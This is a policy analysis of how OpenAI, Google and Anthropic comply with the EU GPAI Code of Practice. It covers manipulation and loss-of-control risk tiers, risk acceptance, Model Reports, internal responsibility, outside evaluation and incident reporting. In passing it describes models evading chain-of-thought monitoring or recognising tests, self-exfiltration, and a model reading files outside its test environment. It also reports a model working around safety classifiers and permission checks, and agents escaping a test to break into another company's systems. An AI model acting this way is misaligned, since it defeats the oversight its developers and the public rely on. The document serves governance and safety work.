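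Neither defence fully accounts for what OpenAI has published. The company says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. This is a statement about its practice, so the gap is not just a matter of how much detail it chose to publish. OpenAI also offers no evidence that monitoring achieves an equal result. On the public text, it meets the Code's requirement to identify manipulation and part of the requirement to analyse it, but not the requirements to set tiers and estimate the risk. These gaps also weaken its decision on whether a model is acceptable, because that decision involves reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".

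### Testing for manipulation before release

The Code does not require a specific test for manipulation. Its general examples of tests include simulations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. A study of manipulation might have some participants discuss a decision with the model while others read ordinary written arguments, and compare how much each group's views changed.

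Whatever method a company chooses must meet the Code's standards of rigour. Good practice includes using a large enough sample, checking statistical significance, and documenting how the test differs from real life. Testers must also draw out the model's full abilities, at least as well as a realistic attacker could. If a model refuses to manipulate anyone, the test measures its refusals and gives little evidence of what it could do once someone gets round the safeguards. The Code therefore provides for evaluation teams to use, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safety mitigations. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests.

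The three companies have made quite different promises. Google assesses a new frontier model against all its critical levels, including the one for manipulation, before the first external release. It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for later versions if their capabilities have increased enough to undermine its earlier conclusion. To get a warning before a model crosses a critical level, Google sets alert thresholds slightly below those levels.

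OpenAI promises tests that indicate whether a model has reached a new tier, but it has no tier for manipulation that a model could reach. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, but these only have to cover the threats in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Any manipulation results would more likely appear in its system cards or in the confidential Model Report for the AI Office.

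These promises do not show how often the companies have tested released models for manipulation, or how the models performed. Readers can look for such results in system cards, which are public. A statement that a model stayed below a threshold would be of little use without the number of participants, the comparison group and the safeguards in place.

### What the companies mean by loss of control

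All three companies have tiers or thresholds related to loss of control, but these describe different things. According to *All Governances Papers* by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, the term appears in SB 53, the Code and several company policies, yet decision-makers lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of what it means.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes any model that evades the controls of its developer or user, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Google's covers models that could significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's voluntary policy has a higher threshold, which is sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing would clearly fall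 under OpenAI's definition, but might not meet Anthropic's threshold.

### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI's tiers combine a model's autonomy with its ability to deceive.

- At tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks with several steps but falls short of human experts. It deceives only in narrow situations in which testers strongly prompt it to.
- At tier 2, it is roughly as effective as a human expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer.
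- At tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect, or rule out, that it is evading human control.

The two abilities need not develop together. A model might outperform every human programmer and still be easy to monitor. OpenAI does not explain which tier such a model would belong to, or whether a model must meet every part of a tier's description. This makes the tiers harder to measure, and a company under commercial pressure could choose the more convenient reading.

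OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except for risks related to AI self-improvement, where models speed up or take over the development of better models. Self-improvement is also the part of loss of control that its Preparedness Framework already tracked. Yet none of the three descriptions mentions AI research, so it is hard to tell which parts are firm. The Code makes no allowance for exploratory tiers. It requires tiers to be appropriate and measurable, though it also expects companies to update their frameworks as knowledge improves.

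Defining a tier by a model's ability to avoid detection is difficult because a model that can hide its abilities from a test will be placed in too low a tier. To address this, the Code requires techniques that minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, as well as a safety margin for tests that underestimate a model. OpenAI treats one-time test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. That practice is probably more useful for managing loss of control than the wording of the tiers.

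### Google's level for stealth and situational awareness

Google builds a similar presumption into its threshold. A model reaches the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level if it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. A model can therefore reach this level even if Google has not proved that it is dangerous.

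Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk of misalignment. The assessment covers the model's tendencies and capabilities, Google's defences, and high-risk internal uses such as automated AI research. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

Version 3.0 of Google's framework had a separate set of critical levels for misalignment, which Google regarded as exploratory. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with AI research and placed stealth among the lower "tracked" levels. This is an improvement because stealth now has a definite procedure. But only critical levels require a safety case, so a stealthy model needs a less demanding justification than a model that has reached one of the two critical levels for AI research.

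Google may also accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. This is the weakest part of the procedure, because much of the evidence about a model's tendencies comes from observing its behaviour. A model at this level is by definition good at understanding its situation, so it might recognise a test and change its behaviour. Google would need evidence that holds even if the model knows it is being observed.

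### Automated research as a warning sign

Google's two critical levels in this domain relate to AI research. The lower one applies when people have used a model to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The higher one applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google is concerned that rapid automated progress would reduce society's ability to manage every other risk. Reaching either level does not mean that a model would escape control.

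Anthropic quantifies the same idea in its voluntary policy. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in one year, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling that speed would mean an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9).

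That definition is more measurable than anything in OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, even though no law requires the policy it comes from. But it gives a late warning, because the condition on speed is met only once the acceleration has begun or is expected soon. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

Anthropic's other relevant threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A system crosses the threshold when it has at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and a company or government relies on it heavily and gives it extensive access to sensitive assets. This is a realistic way to think about sabotage, because a capable model can do less damage without access. However, the Code requires tiers that start from capabilities, so Anthropic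 could not copy this threshold into its compliance document without adapting it.

### Safeguards against loss of control

Better tiers are of little use if a company does not know what to do when a model reaches them. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* described the safeguards against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped", with providers typically listing open research questions instead of safeguards.

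The newer documents are somewhat more concrete. Google lists monitoring, audits, alignment training and limits on what a model can access. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activities and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test its models' tendencies systematically. But it ties these plans to the threshold for automated research and does not guarantee they will be enough. OpenAI's compliance document lists no safeguards specific to loss of control. Its limited coverage of internal models is also a weakness, because a model could evade its developer's control before anyone outside has access to it.

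## Accepting risk, reporting it to the AI Office and assigning responsibility

After testing a model against its risk tiers, a company decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Code regulates how it decides, what it tells the AI Office and who inside the company is responsible. OpenAI's and Google's published frameworks include much of this procedure, in looser terms than the Code's.

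### From analysis to a decision

The *Code of Practice* (2025) divides the analysis of each systemic risk into five parts. If the risk is that a model helps criminals attack hospital computer systems, the company gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of competing models. It tests how much of an attack the model can carry out, then traces the steps from the model's output to the harm and estimates how probable and severe that harm would be. After release, it monitors the model for signs that the estimate was wrong.

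The company compares the results with the criteria in its Framework. It must also explain why these criteria keep each risk, and all the risks combined, acceptable. The combined risk matters because a model could stay just below the tiers for both cyber offence and manipulation and still help someone attack a hospital by sending its staff persuasive messages with malicious software attached.

The company must add a safety margin because tests may underestimate a model's capabilities, those capabilities may improve after the assessment, and people may get round the safeguards. Suppose a model reaches a tier when it completes 50 per cent of a set of attack tasks, and the company's earlier tests gave scores about ten percentage points too low. A sensible margin would treat a score of 40 per cent as reaching the tier. The Code does not fix the size of the margin, so two companies could reach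 different decisions from the same score for the same model.

If the risks are not acceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must reduce them before proceeding. Besides adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, it may have to restrict access to the model, withhold it or recall it. The rule applies to development and use as well as release, so a company cannot finish training a model with unacceptable risks and keep it for its own staff.

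### OpenAI's acceptance determination

OpenAI's compliance document uses the Code's term "systemic risk acceptance determination" as a heading. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests with performance levels it has chosen in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier. If the model scores high, OpenAI considers other evidence, such as red-teaming by experts, before making a "holistic judgment".

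This is reasonable, since a model can do well on a test and still fail at the real task. But it also gives a company that wants to release a model some room to explain away a high score. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out that the model had reached it, which leaves less room for such explanations, but it does not promise to do this every time.

The decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient, reviews the tiers and adds a safety margin. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further mitigations, but it does not publish the level at which risk becomes too high. It also does not explicitly promise to stop developing such a model, although the Code's rule covers development.

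OpenAI records why it considers the risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The Code requires this in nearly the same words. For example, a company might release a model with strong biological capabilities because its filters have withstood months of attack, a justification that would no longer hold if someone published a reliable way round them. Naming such conditions is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because the company commits itself in advance to what would count as evidence against its decision.

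### Google's rules for accepting risk

Google's five-step process closely resembles the Code's sequence. The most specific addition in version 3.1 is the "material capability change assessment", a check on whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment. Companies often keep training a model after its release, and fully assessing every version would be slow.

Google runs this check after a round of post-training (training that refines a model after the main training run). It looks at the new version's origin, size, performance on general benchmarks and the types of data it handles. If the version is meaningfully more capable, Google considers whether the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks, and may run short versions of its early warning tests. It requires a new full assessment only if it decides the increase could undermine that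 justification. The Code uses nearly the same phrase to define when a company must update a Model Report, so Google appears to have built the Code's test into its own process.

If a model has reached one of Google's capability levels for misuse, AI research or stealth, Google must judge its safeguards sufficient before releasing the model externally. For AI research or stealth, it must also make that judgement before high-risk internal use.

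In both cases, Google can develop the model further before its deployment safeguards are sufficient, as long as it judges that the model's weights are adequately secured. This is defensible for misuse, because outsiders cannot misuse a model without access to it. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the danger could arise while Google is still training and testing the model.

Google also reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if a competitor's public model is similarly capable and has weak safeguards. That may be true of a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. The Code allows a narrower comparison, in which a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model only if it knows the reference model well and has no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks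 are unacceptable. A competitor's poorly protected model is unlikely to qualify.

Google's equivalent of a safety margin is the gap between its alert thresholds and its critical levels. Google may run its tests more often or move an alert threshold if models improve faster than expected. It may also adjust a threshold after a model has reached it, if further analysis shows that the model is still far from the critical level. Such a change can correct a test that was too easy, but Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change was justified or just convenient.

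Neither company explains how it judges all of a model's risks together, as the Code requires. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, welcomes the clearer five steps but asks Google for more detail on how it will assess and communicate a model's overall risk.

### What goes into a Model Report

A company must give the AI Office a Model Report that contains a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the safety margins, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. The report must also describe the results of any outside evaluation.

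The company must also submit all test results that matter for understanding the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the risk that remains with safeguards in place against what the model can do when testers draw out its full abilities. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help the AI Office see, for instance, whether a model scored low on a hacking test because it lacked the ability or because it refused the tasks. Five samples from a test with thousands of tasks could easily miss such refusals, but the AI Office may ask for more.

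The company's report must also specify the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. It must include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user writes anything. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that requiring a specification formalises an existing practice, since OpenAI already publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for Claude. The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, which should give the AI Office some warning of more capable versions.

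The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model reaches the market. Only national security law can justify redactions. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version immediately, giving its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. Even with the extension, the company must complete the risk assessment before release.

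OpenAI says it documents its assessments in a Model Report for each model its framework covers, and uses the same report for the "Transparency Reports" that SB 53 requires. Google makes a weaker commitment in its framework, saying it "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. As a signatory of the Code, Google must still give the AI Office a Model Report for every systemic-risk model, including those that reach none of the framework's critical levels.

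Some critics doubt that such reports will give the AI Office enough information. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies choose what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her argument overstates the problem for signatories, who must explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed and keep records of key decisions that it can request. But she is right that providers' criteria are hard to compare, since two providers could both call a risk acceptable and mean quite different things.

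### When a company must update the report

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds in some material respect. The *Code of Practice* gives these examples:

- One of the lapse conditions in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or soon will.
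- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better testing methods, or flaws in the old tests, suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

The company normally has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. But if the company itself has changed the model and wants to offer the new version on the market, it must complete both a full risk assessment and the update before releasing the change. Each update includes a changelog, and the AI Office should receive the update within five business days of the company's final approval.

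A company must also update its report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk identified.

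OpenAI repeats most of these rules and limits them to models covered by the EU AI Act. But it promises only to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, whereas the Code requires an updated report unless an exception applies. OpenAI also skips the update if capabilities have not *materially* changed, and does not mention tendencies. If a model became more inclined to deceive its users without becoming more capable, the Code would still require the six-monthly update, but OpenAI's wording might not. OpenAI does not promise to finish an update before it releases a changed model.

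These differences make the public text an unreliable guide to when a new report is due, but they do not reduce OpenAI's commitments as a signatory.

### A worked example

Suppose a company releases its most capable model on 15 January, offers a further-trained version on 15 April and plans to release a more capable successor on 10 August. No incidents occur, and the company makes no other changes to the model.

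| Date | Situation | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | First release | A Model Report, but no update yet |
| 15 April | The training has materially changed the model's capabilities | An update, complete before the new version reaches the market |
| 15 April | The training has changed the model only slightly | No update |
| 15 July | The company updated the report in April | No update, because the model has not changed since |
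| 15 July | The company did not update the report in April | No update, because the successor is less than a month away |
| 10 August | The successor is released | A Model Report for the successor |

The outcome in July depends on the successor's planned release date. If it were due on 20 August, a company that had skipped the April update would owe one by 15 July, because the release would be more than a month away. The company could not argue that the model was unchanged, because the April training changed it slightly.

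The company might still qualify for the exception for similarly safe models. The January version has been fully assessed, so it can serve as the reference model. The company need not update the report if the April version scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, or only so slightly higher that the risk does not materially increase, and if nothing else suggests greater risk. In this case, OpenAI's word "materially" and the Code could lead to the same result, but the Code requires benchmark evidence for every risk.

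If the company skipped the July update and then postponed the successor from August to October, its reason for skipping the update would no longer apply. The Code does not address this case, but the sensible reading is that the company would then owe the update without further delay. OpenAI's exception applies when it "plan[s] to release" a more capable model, which more easily covers a release that is later postponed.

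After 10 August, the older model needs further six-monthly updates only if it is still among the company's most capable models. An incident or another material change could still trigger an update.

### Who is responsible inside the company

The quality of these decisions depends on the people who make and check them, so Commitment 8 requires a company to allocate four responsibilities. Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient.

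- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with this work and checks it. This person must not also run research or products.
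- **Assurance:** someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the whole process is adequate.

The separation is meant to ensure that an executive who wants to launch a product is not the only judge of its risks. Assurance adds a check on the risk managers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how internal auditors could provide this check, and notes that they are already standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions. A company may outsource some or all of the work.

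The people with these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Possible signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a policy of not retaliating against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

OpenAI divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board of directors exercises "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. This gives the AI Office a specific company to deal with inside the EU. However, OpenAI does not say whether the Irish directors can stop a release, or whether they control the staff and computing power needed to test a model. If the parent company makes those decisions,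 the directors could be responsible for a risk that they cannot change.

OpenAI's published text is also less specific about the other three responsibilities. It mentions legal and compliance reviews and a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations, but does not name an executive who owns the risks, an independent executive who monitors them or an internal auditor. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

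Google's framework is vaguer still. Its one paragraph on governance states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and that there are escalation procedures. An unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides whether residual risk is acceptable. The GovAI researcher objected that Google does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

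Both companies wrote these passages before the European Commission published detailed advice on the subject, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, on 28 October 2026. The paper concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and gives companies a detailed checklist and a list of priorities. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and on general principles of EU law, including *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect.

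On that principle, a board that receives reports but cannot get more information or influence a release would hardly count as oversight. The European Commission report also confirms that a company must describe in its Safety and Security Framework how it allocates all four responsibilities. OpenAI's public summary clearly assigns only oversight, and Google's framework assigns none of the four to a named person or body. The AI Office could start by asking the Irish directors what they would do if they disagreed with a launch.

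## Evaluation by outside experts

When a board questions a launch, it relies on test results produced mostly by the company's own staff. These employees may have blind spots, and their employer wants to release the model. The Code therefore also requires signatories to have outsiders test their models. OpenAI and Google promise much less in their published frameworks.

### When outsiders must test a model

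Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice* requires a signatory to ensure that adequately qualified, independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model. The duty applies "with regards to the systemic risk", which most naturally means each risk separately. An outside test of a model's knowledge of biology would then not meet the duty for cyber offence. The duty also extends to monitoring after release, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

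Under the Code, a company needs no outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. A model placed on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if it meets the Code's other conditions, even if no outsider tested it. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

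Claude Opus 5 might qualify for the exception, whether or not Anthropic relied on it. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already available. However, overall capability alone would not show that the model qualifies, because a model could be weaker in general but better at finding software vulnerabilities.

The other exception applies when a company searches for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It may then proceed without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

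A company with no evaluators lined up would need about eight weeks, four for the call and four for the tests. Anthropic published the system cards for Opus 5 and its next model less than six weeks apart, so a developer working at that pace needs standing arrangements with evaluators. The Code also doesn't cover the case where evaluators turn down an offer because its terms are poor. The sensible reading is that a search that fails for this reason doesn't count, since the company has to offer adequate access and time.

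### Qualifications and access

Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and appropriate information security. They must agree to protect any confidential information they need. "Independent external" evaluators do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and they reach their conclusions free from its control.

The company must give them the same kinds of resources as its own evaluation teams:

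- access to the model, including, as appropriate, its chain of thought, its internal computations and a version with the fewest safety mitigations
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time, usually at least 20 business days
- enough computing power and engineering support

The company may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could learn the questions and prepare its next model for them.

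The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave a lot open to interpretation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make them more precise. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and read its answers, sometimes with the chain of thought, but get little other information. At the middle level, they see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information about it. At the highest level, they can inspect all of its internals and train it further.

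Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates or models with low systemic risk, the middle level for significant jumps in capability, and the highest for step changes or when the release depends on the result.

This is their own reading of the Code, and it shows a weakness in the text. The Code defines best practice as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as best. If providers accept that outside evaluators may only query a model, query-only access becomes best practice, and a company can call it appropriate. The AI Office would then have to argue that the particular risk required more access.

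Companies have reasons for caution. A tester who sees a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, and a tester who works for several developers could carry knowledge between them. A dishonest tester could also use a version without safeguards to help plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that show some of a model's internals without releasing its weights. They point out that other industries already use many such controls.

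### The developers' wording

OpenAI writes in its compliance document that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This input may include independent evaluations, stress tests of safeguards for models near a new tier, and opinions for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also lists "resource-intensive third party evaluations" among the evidence it considers besides its own test scores. This second statement is firmer, but OpenAI could still satisfy it with expert red-teaming and no outside evaluation.

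Google's framework provides for outside experts "as needed", which likewise leaves the decision to the company.

Anthropic engages external evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. The evaluators test versions of the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic uses their input in its decisions about systemic risks and the launch. This describes an actual practice and comes closer to the Code than OpenAI's or Google's wording, although Anthropic does not say that outsiders test every model for every systemic risk.

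*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most providers describe significant actions in terms that leave them discretion, such as "may consider", and warned that this could limit outside accountability.

Permissive wording does not in itself breach the Code. A company that signs the Code commits to its rule, whatever the company's public summary says, and the unredacted framework may repeat the rule in full. Read literally, OpenAI's "may" is also compatible with a duty that has exceptions. The company's legal position depends on what it does and what it tells the AI Office.

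The company must state in its Model Report why it chose a particular evaluator, what access and resources the evaluator had, and whether and how the results influenced the decision to proceed. The evaluator may instead give the details of its access directly to the AI Office. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the company must show which exception applied.

None of this helps a reader who has only the public text. The wording "may solicit" is consistent with OpenAI releasing a model without any outside test for cyber offence, and also with a month of testing by five organisations. If there were no outside test, a reader would need to know whether an exception applied to tell whether OpenAI had broken the Code's rule. That explanation is in the Model Report, which only the AI Office has to receive, and even a published summary needs to contain only high-level results and mitigations.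 OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence that commits it to outside tests for each systemic risk unless the Code exempts the model.

The evaluators may be a better source. The Code requires a company to include the evaluators' available reports in the Model Report and to let evaluators control the publication of their findings as far as confidentiality obligations allow. What the public learns therefore depends largely on the agreement an evaluator negotiates before testing starts.

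### Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to have at least one external party review a Risk Report if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits so much from its public version that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects members of Anthropic's board, can also request a review at any time.

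The reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and Anthropic avoids teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies like it. The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewers. They then receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, and whether the public redactions are justified, and they say where they disagree with the report.

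These are demanding standards, and the rule on personal relationships is more specific than anything in the Code's definition of independence. But the conditions make a compulsory review rare. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and that its effect on the pace of AI research was in line with existing trends. On that judgment, the model had not crossed the threshold, so a review would not have been compulsory however heavily Anthropic redacted the report. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic omits these conditions and describes Risk Reports simply as "subject to review by independent external parties".

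The review also comes late. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the reviewers may receive it up to a week after that. Their comments could appear more than a month after the approval. Anthropic calls the process an experiment and hopes eventually to complete the review before the board sees the report.

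### Which outsiders the Code counts

Appendix 3.5 requires outsiders to "conduct model evaluations". That excludes people who only read what the company has written, however critical they are.

| Type of outsider | What they do | Can they satisfy Appendix 3.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Test the model | Yes, for the risks they test |
| Private testing organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research | Test the model | Yes, if they are independent of the company |
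| Reviewers of a written risk case | Assess the company's evidence and reasoning | No |
| Auditors | Check whether the company follows its procedures | No |

Government institutes easily meet the definition of independence, and the Code does not require evaluators to be European. Private organisations are a harder case because developers may pay them. A fee does not obviously make an evaluator financially dependent, and the Code's reference to contractual safeguards implies that contracts are acceptable. But an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

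*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers have considerable power over the terms of an evaluation and that evaluators depend on them for access to future models. An evaluator might therefore soften its conclusions even if it receives no fee. The Code requires evaluators to be free from the company's control but does not guarantee them access to the next model. A company could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one that is equally qualified, although it would have to justify the choice to the AI Office.

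Reviewers and auditors may still help a company meet its other commitments, since the Code lists external assurance as one way to check that risk management is adequate. Anthropic plans to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it has followed the main procedures in its voluntary policy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an annual independent audit. The law also requires them to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could find that a company had followed every procedure without learning how well its model writes malicious code.

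### Who has tested the models

Outside testing was already part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made voluntarily in 2024, before the Code. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used external evaluations in their risk assessments before release. The AI Act's duties have applied since August 2025, but they have not clearly changed how much access evaluators get. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues cited reports by METR and OpenAI as signs of some improvement, because testers had received the chain of thought and more time. They still found that access was inconsistent and that evaluators typically had days rather than weeks.

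Apollo Research and the UK AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025. This left them little time to adapt their methods to a new model or repeat a surprising result. The Code gives a figure of 20 business days, about four times as long, but only as an example, and the AI Office was lenient with signatories in the first year, so the shorter period was not necessarily a breach.

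Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's rule with the outside testing of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from five other companies. Some of those companies, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have not signed the Code.

A year after Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from this ability was low. Outsiders also tested the safeguards against cyber misuse. One external partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

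eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident in which investigators found no real-world harm. It later resumed them and imposed security requirements on the evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

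The Code does not entitle the AISI, or any other particular evaluator, to test a model. But a self-imposed pause does not count as a failed search for an evaluator, and the exception for similar models would not have covered cyber offence, because Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Anthropic therefore still needed a qualified outsider to evaluate that risk. Whether tests of the safeguards were enough is debatable, because the Code counts them as model evaluations but they may reveal little about the model's underlying abilities.

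Outside testing could also have helped assess harmful manipulation. In Anthropic's own test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the company's "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and used simulated people as targets. An independent study with human participants could have addressed the problem of simulated targets.

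Some risks are hard to evaluate from outside even with plenty of time. Anthropic gives external evaluators access through an API, an interface for sending requests to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most third-party evaluations across the industry have not included access to developers' live internal systems, but some of the evidence on loss of control comes from those systems. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it checked. An evaluator who can only query the model cannot tell how many such cases the monitoring missed.

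## Reporting serious incidents

Internal and external tests won't catch every danger, so Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code's ninth commitment sets deadlines of two to 15 days. A year after the Code appeared, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. The reporting rules were poorly suited to this kind of incident.

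### What counts as a serious incident

The *Code of Practice* relies on the definition in Article 3 of the AI Act. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
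- serious harm to property or the environment

This list does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code nevertheless sets a deadline for reporting serious ones, including cyberattacks, the theft of model weights, and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. If the Code and the Act conflict, the Act's definition prevails, so a company whose weights were stolen could argue that it has nothing to report until someone is harmed. That argument would be risky for a signatory, because the Code explicitly covers such thefts and stolen weights are valuable property.

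The duty to report applies even if a company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The model's role can be indirect, such as writing malicious software that a criminal later uses to shut down a hospital.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company does not have to file a separate report for a near miss. However, if a serious incident follows, the company must report any related pattern it has detected, which may include data on earlier near misses.

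### How a company must look for incidents

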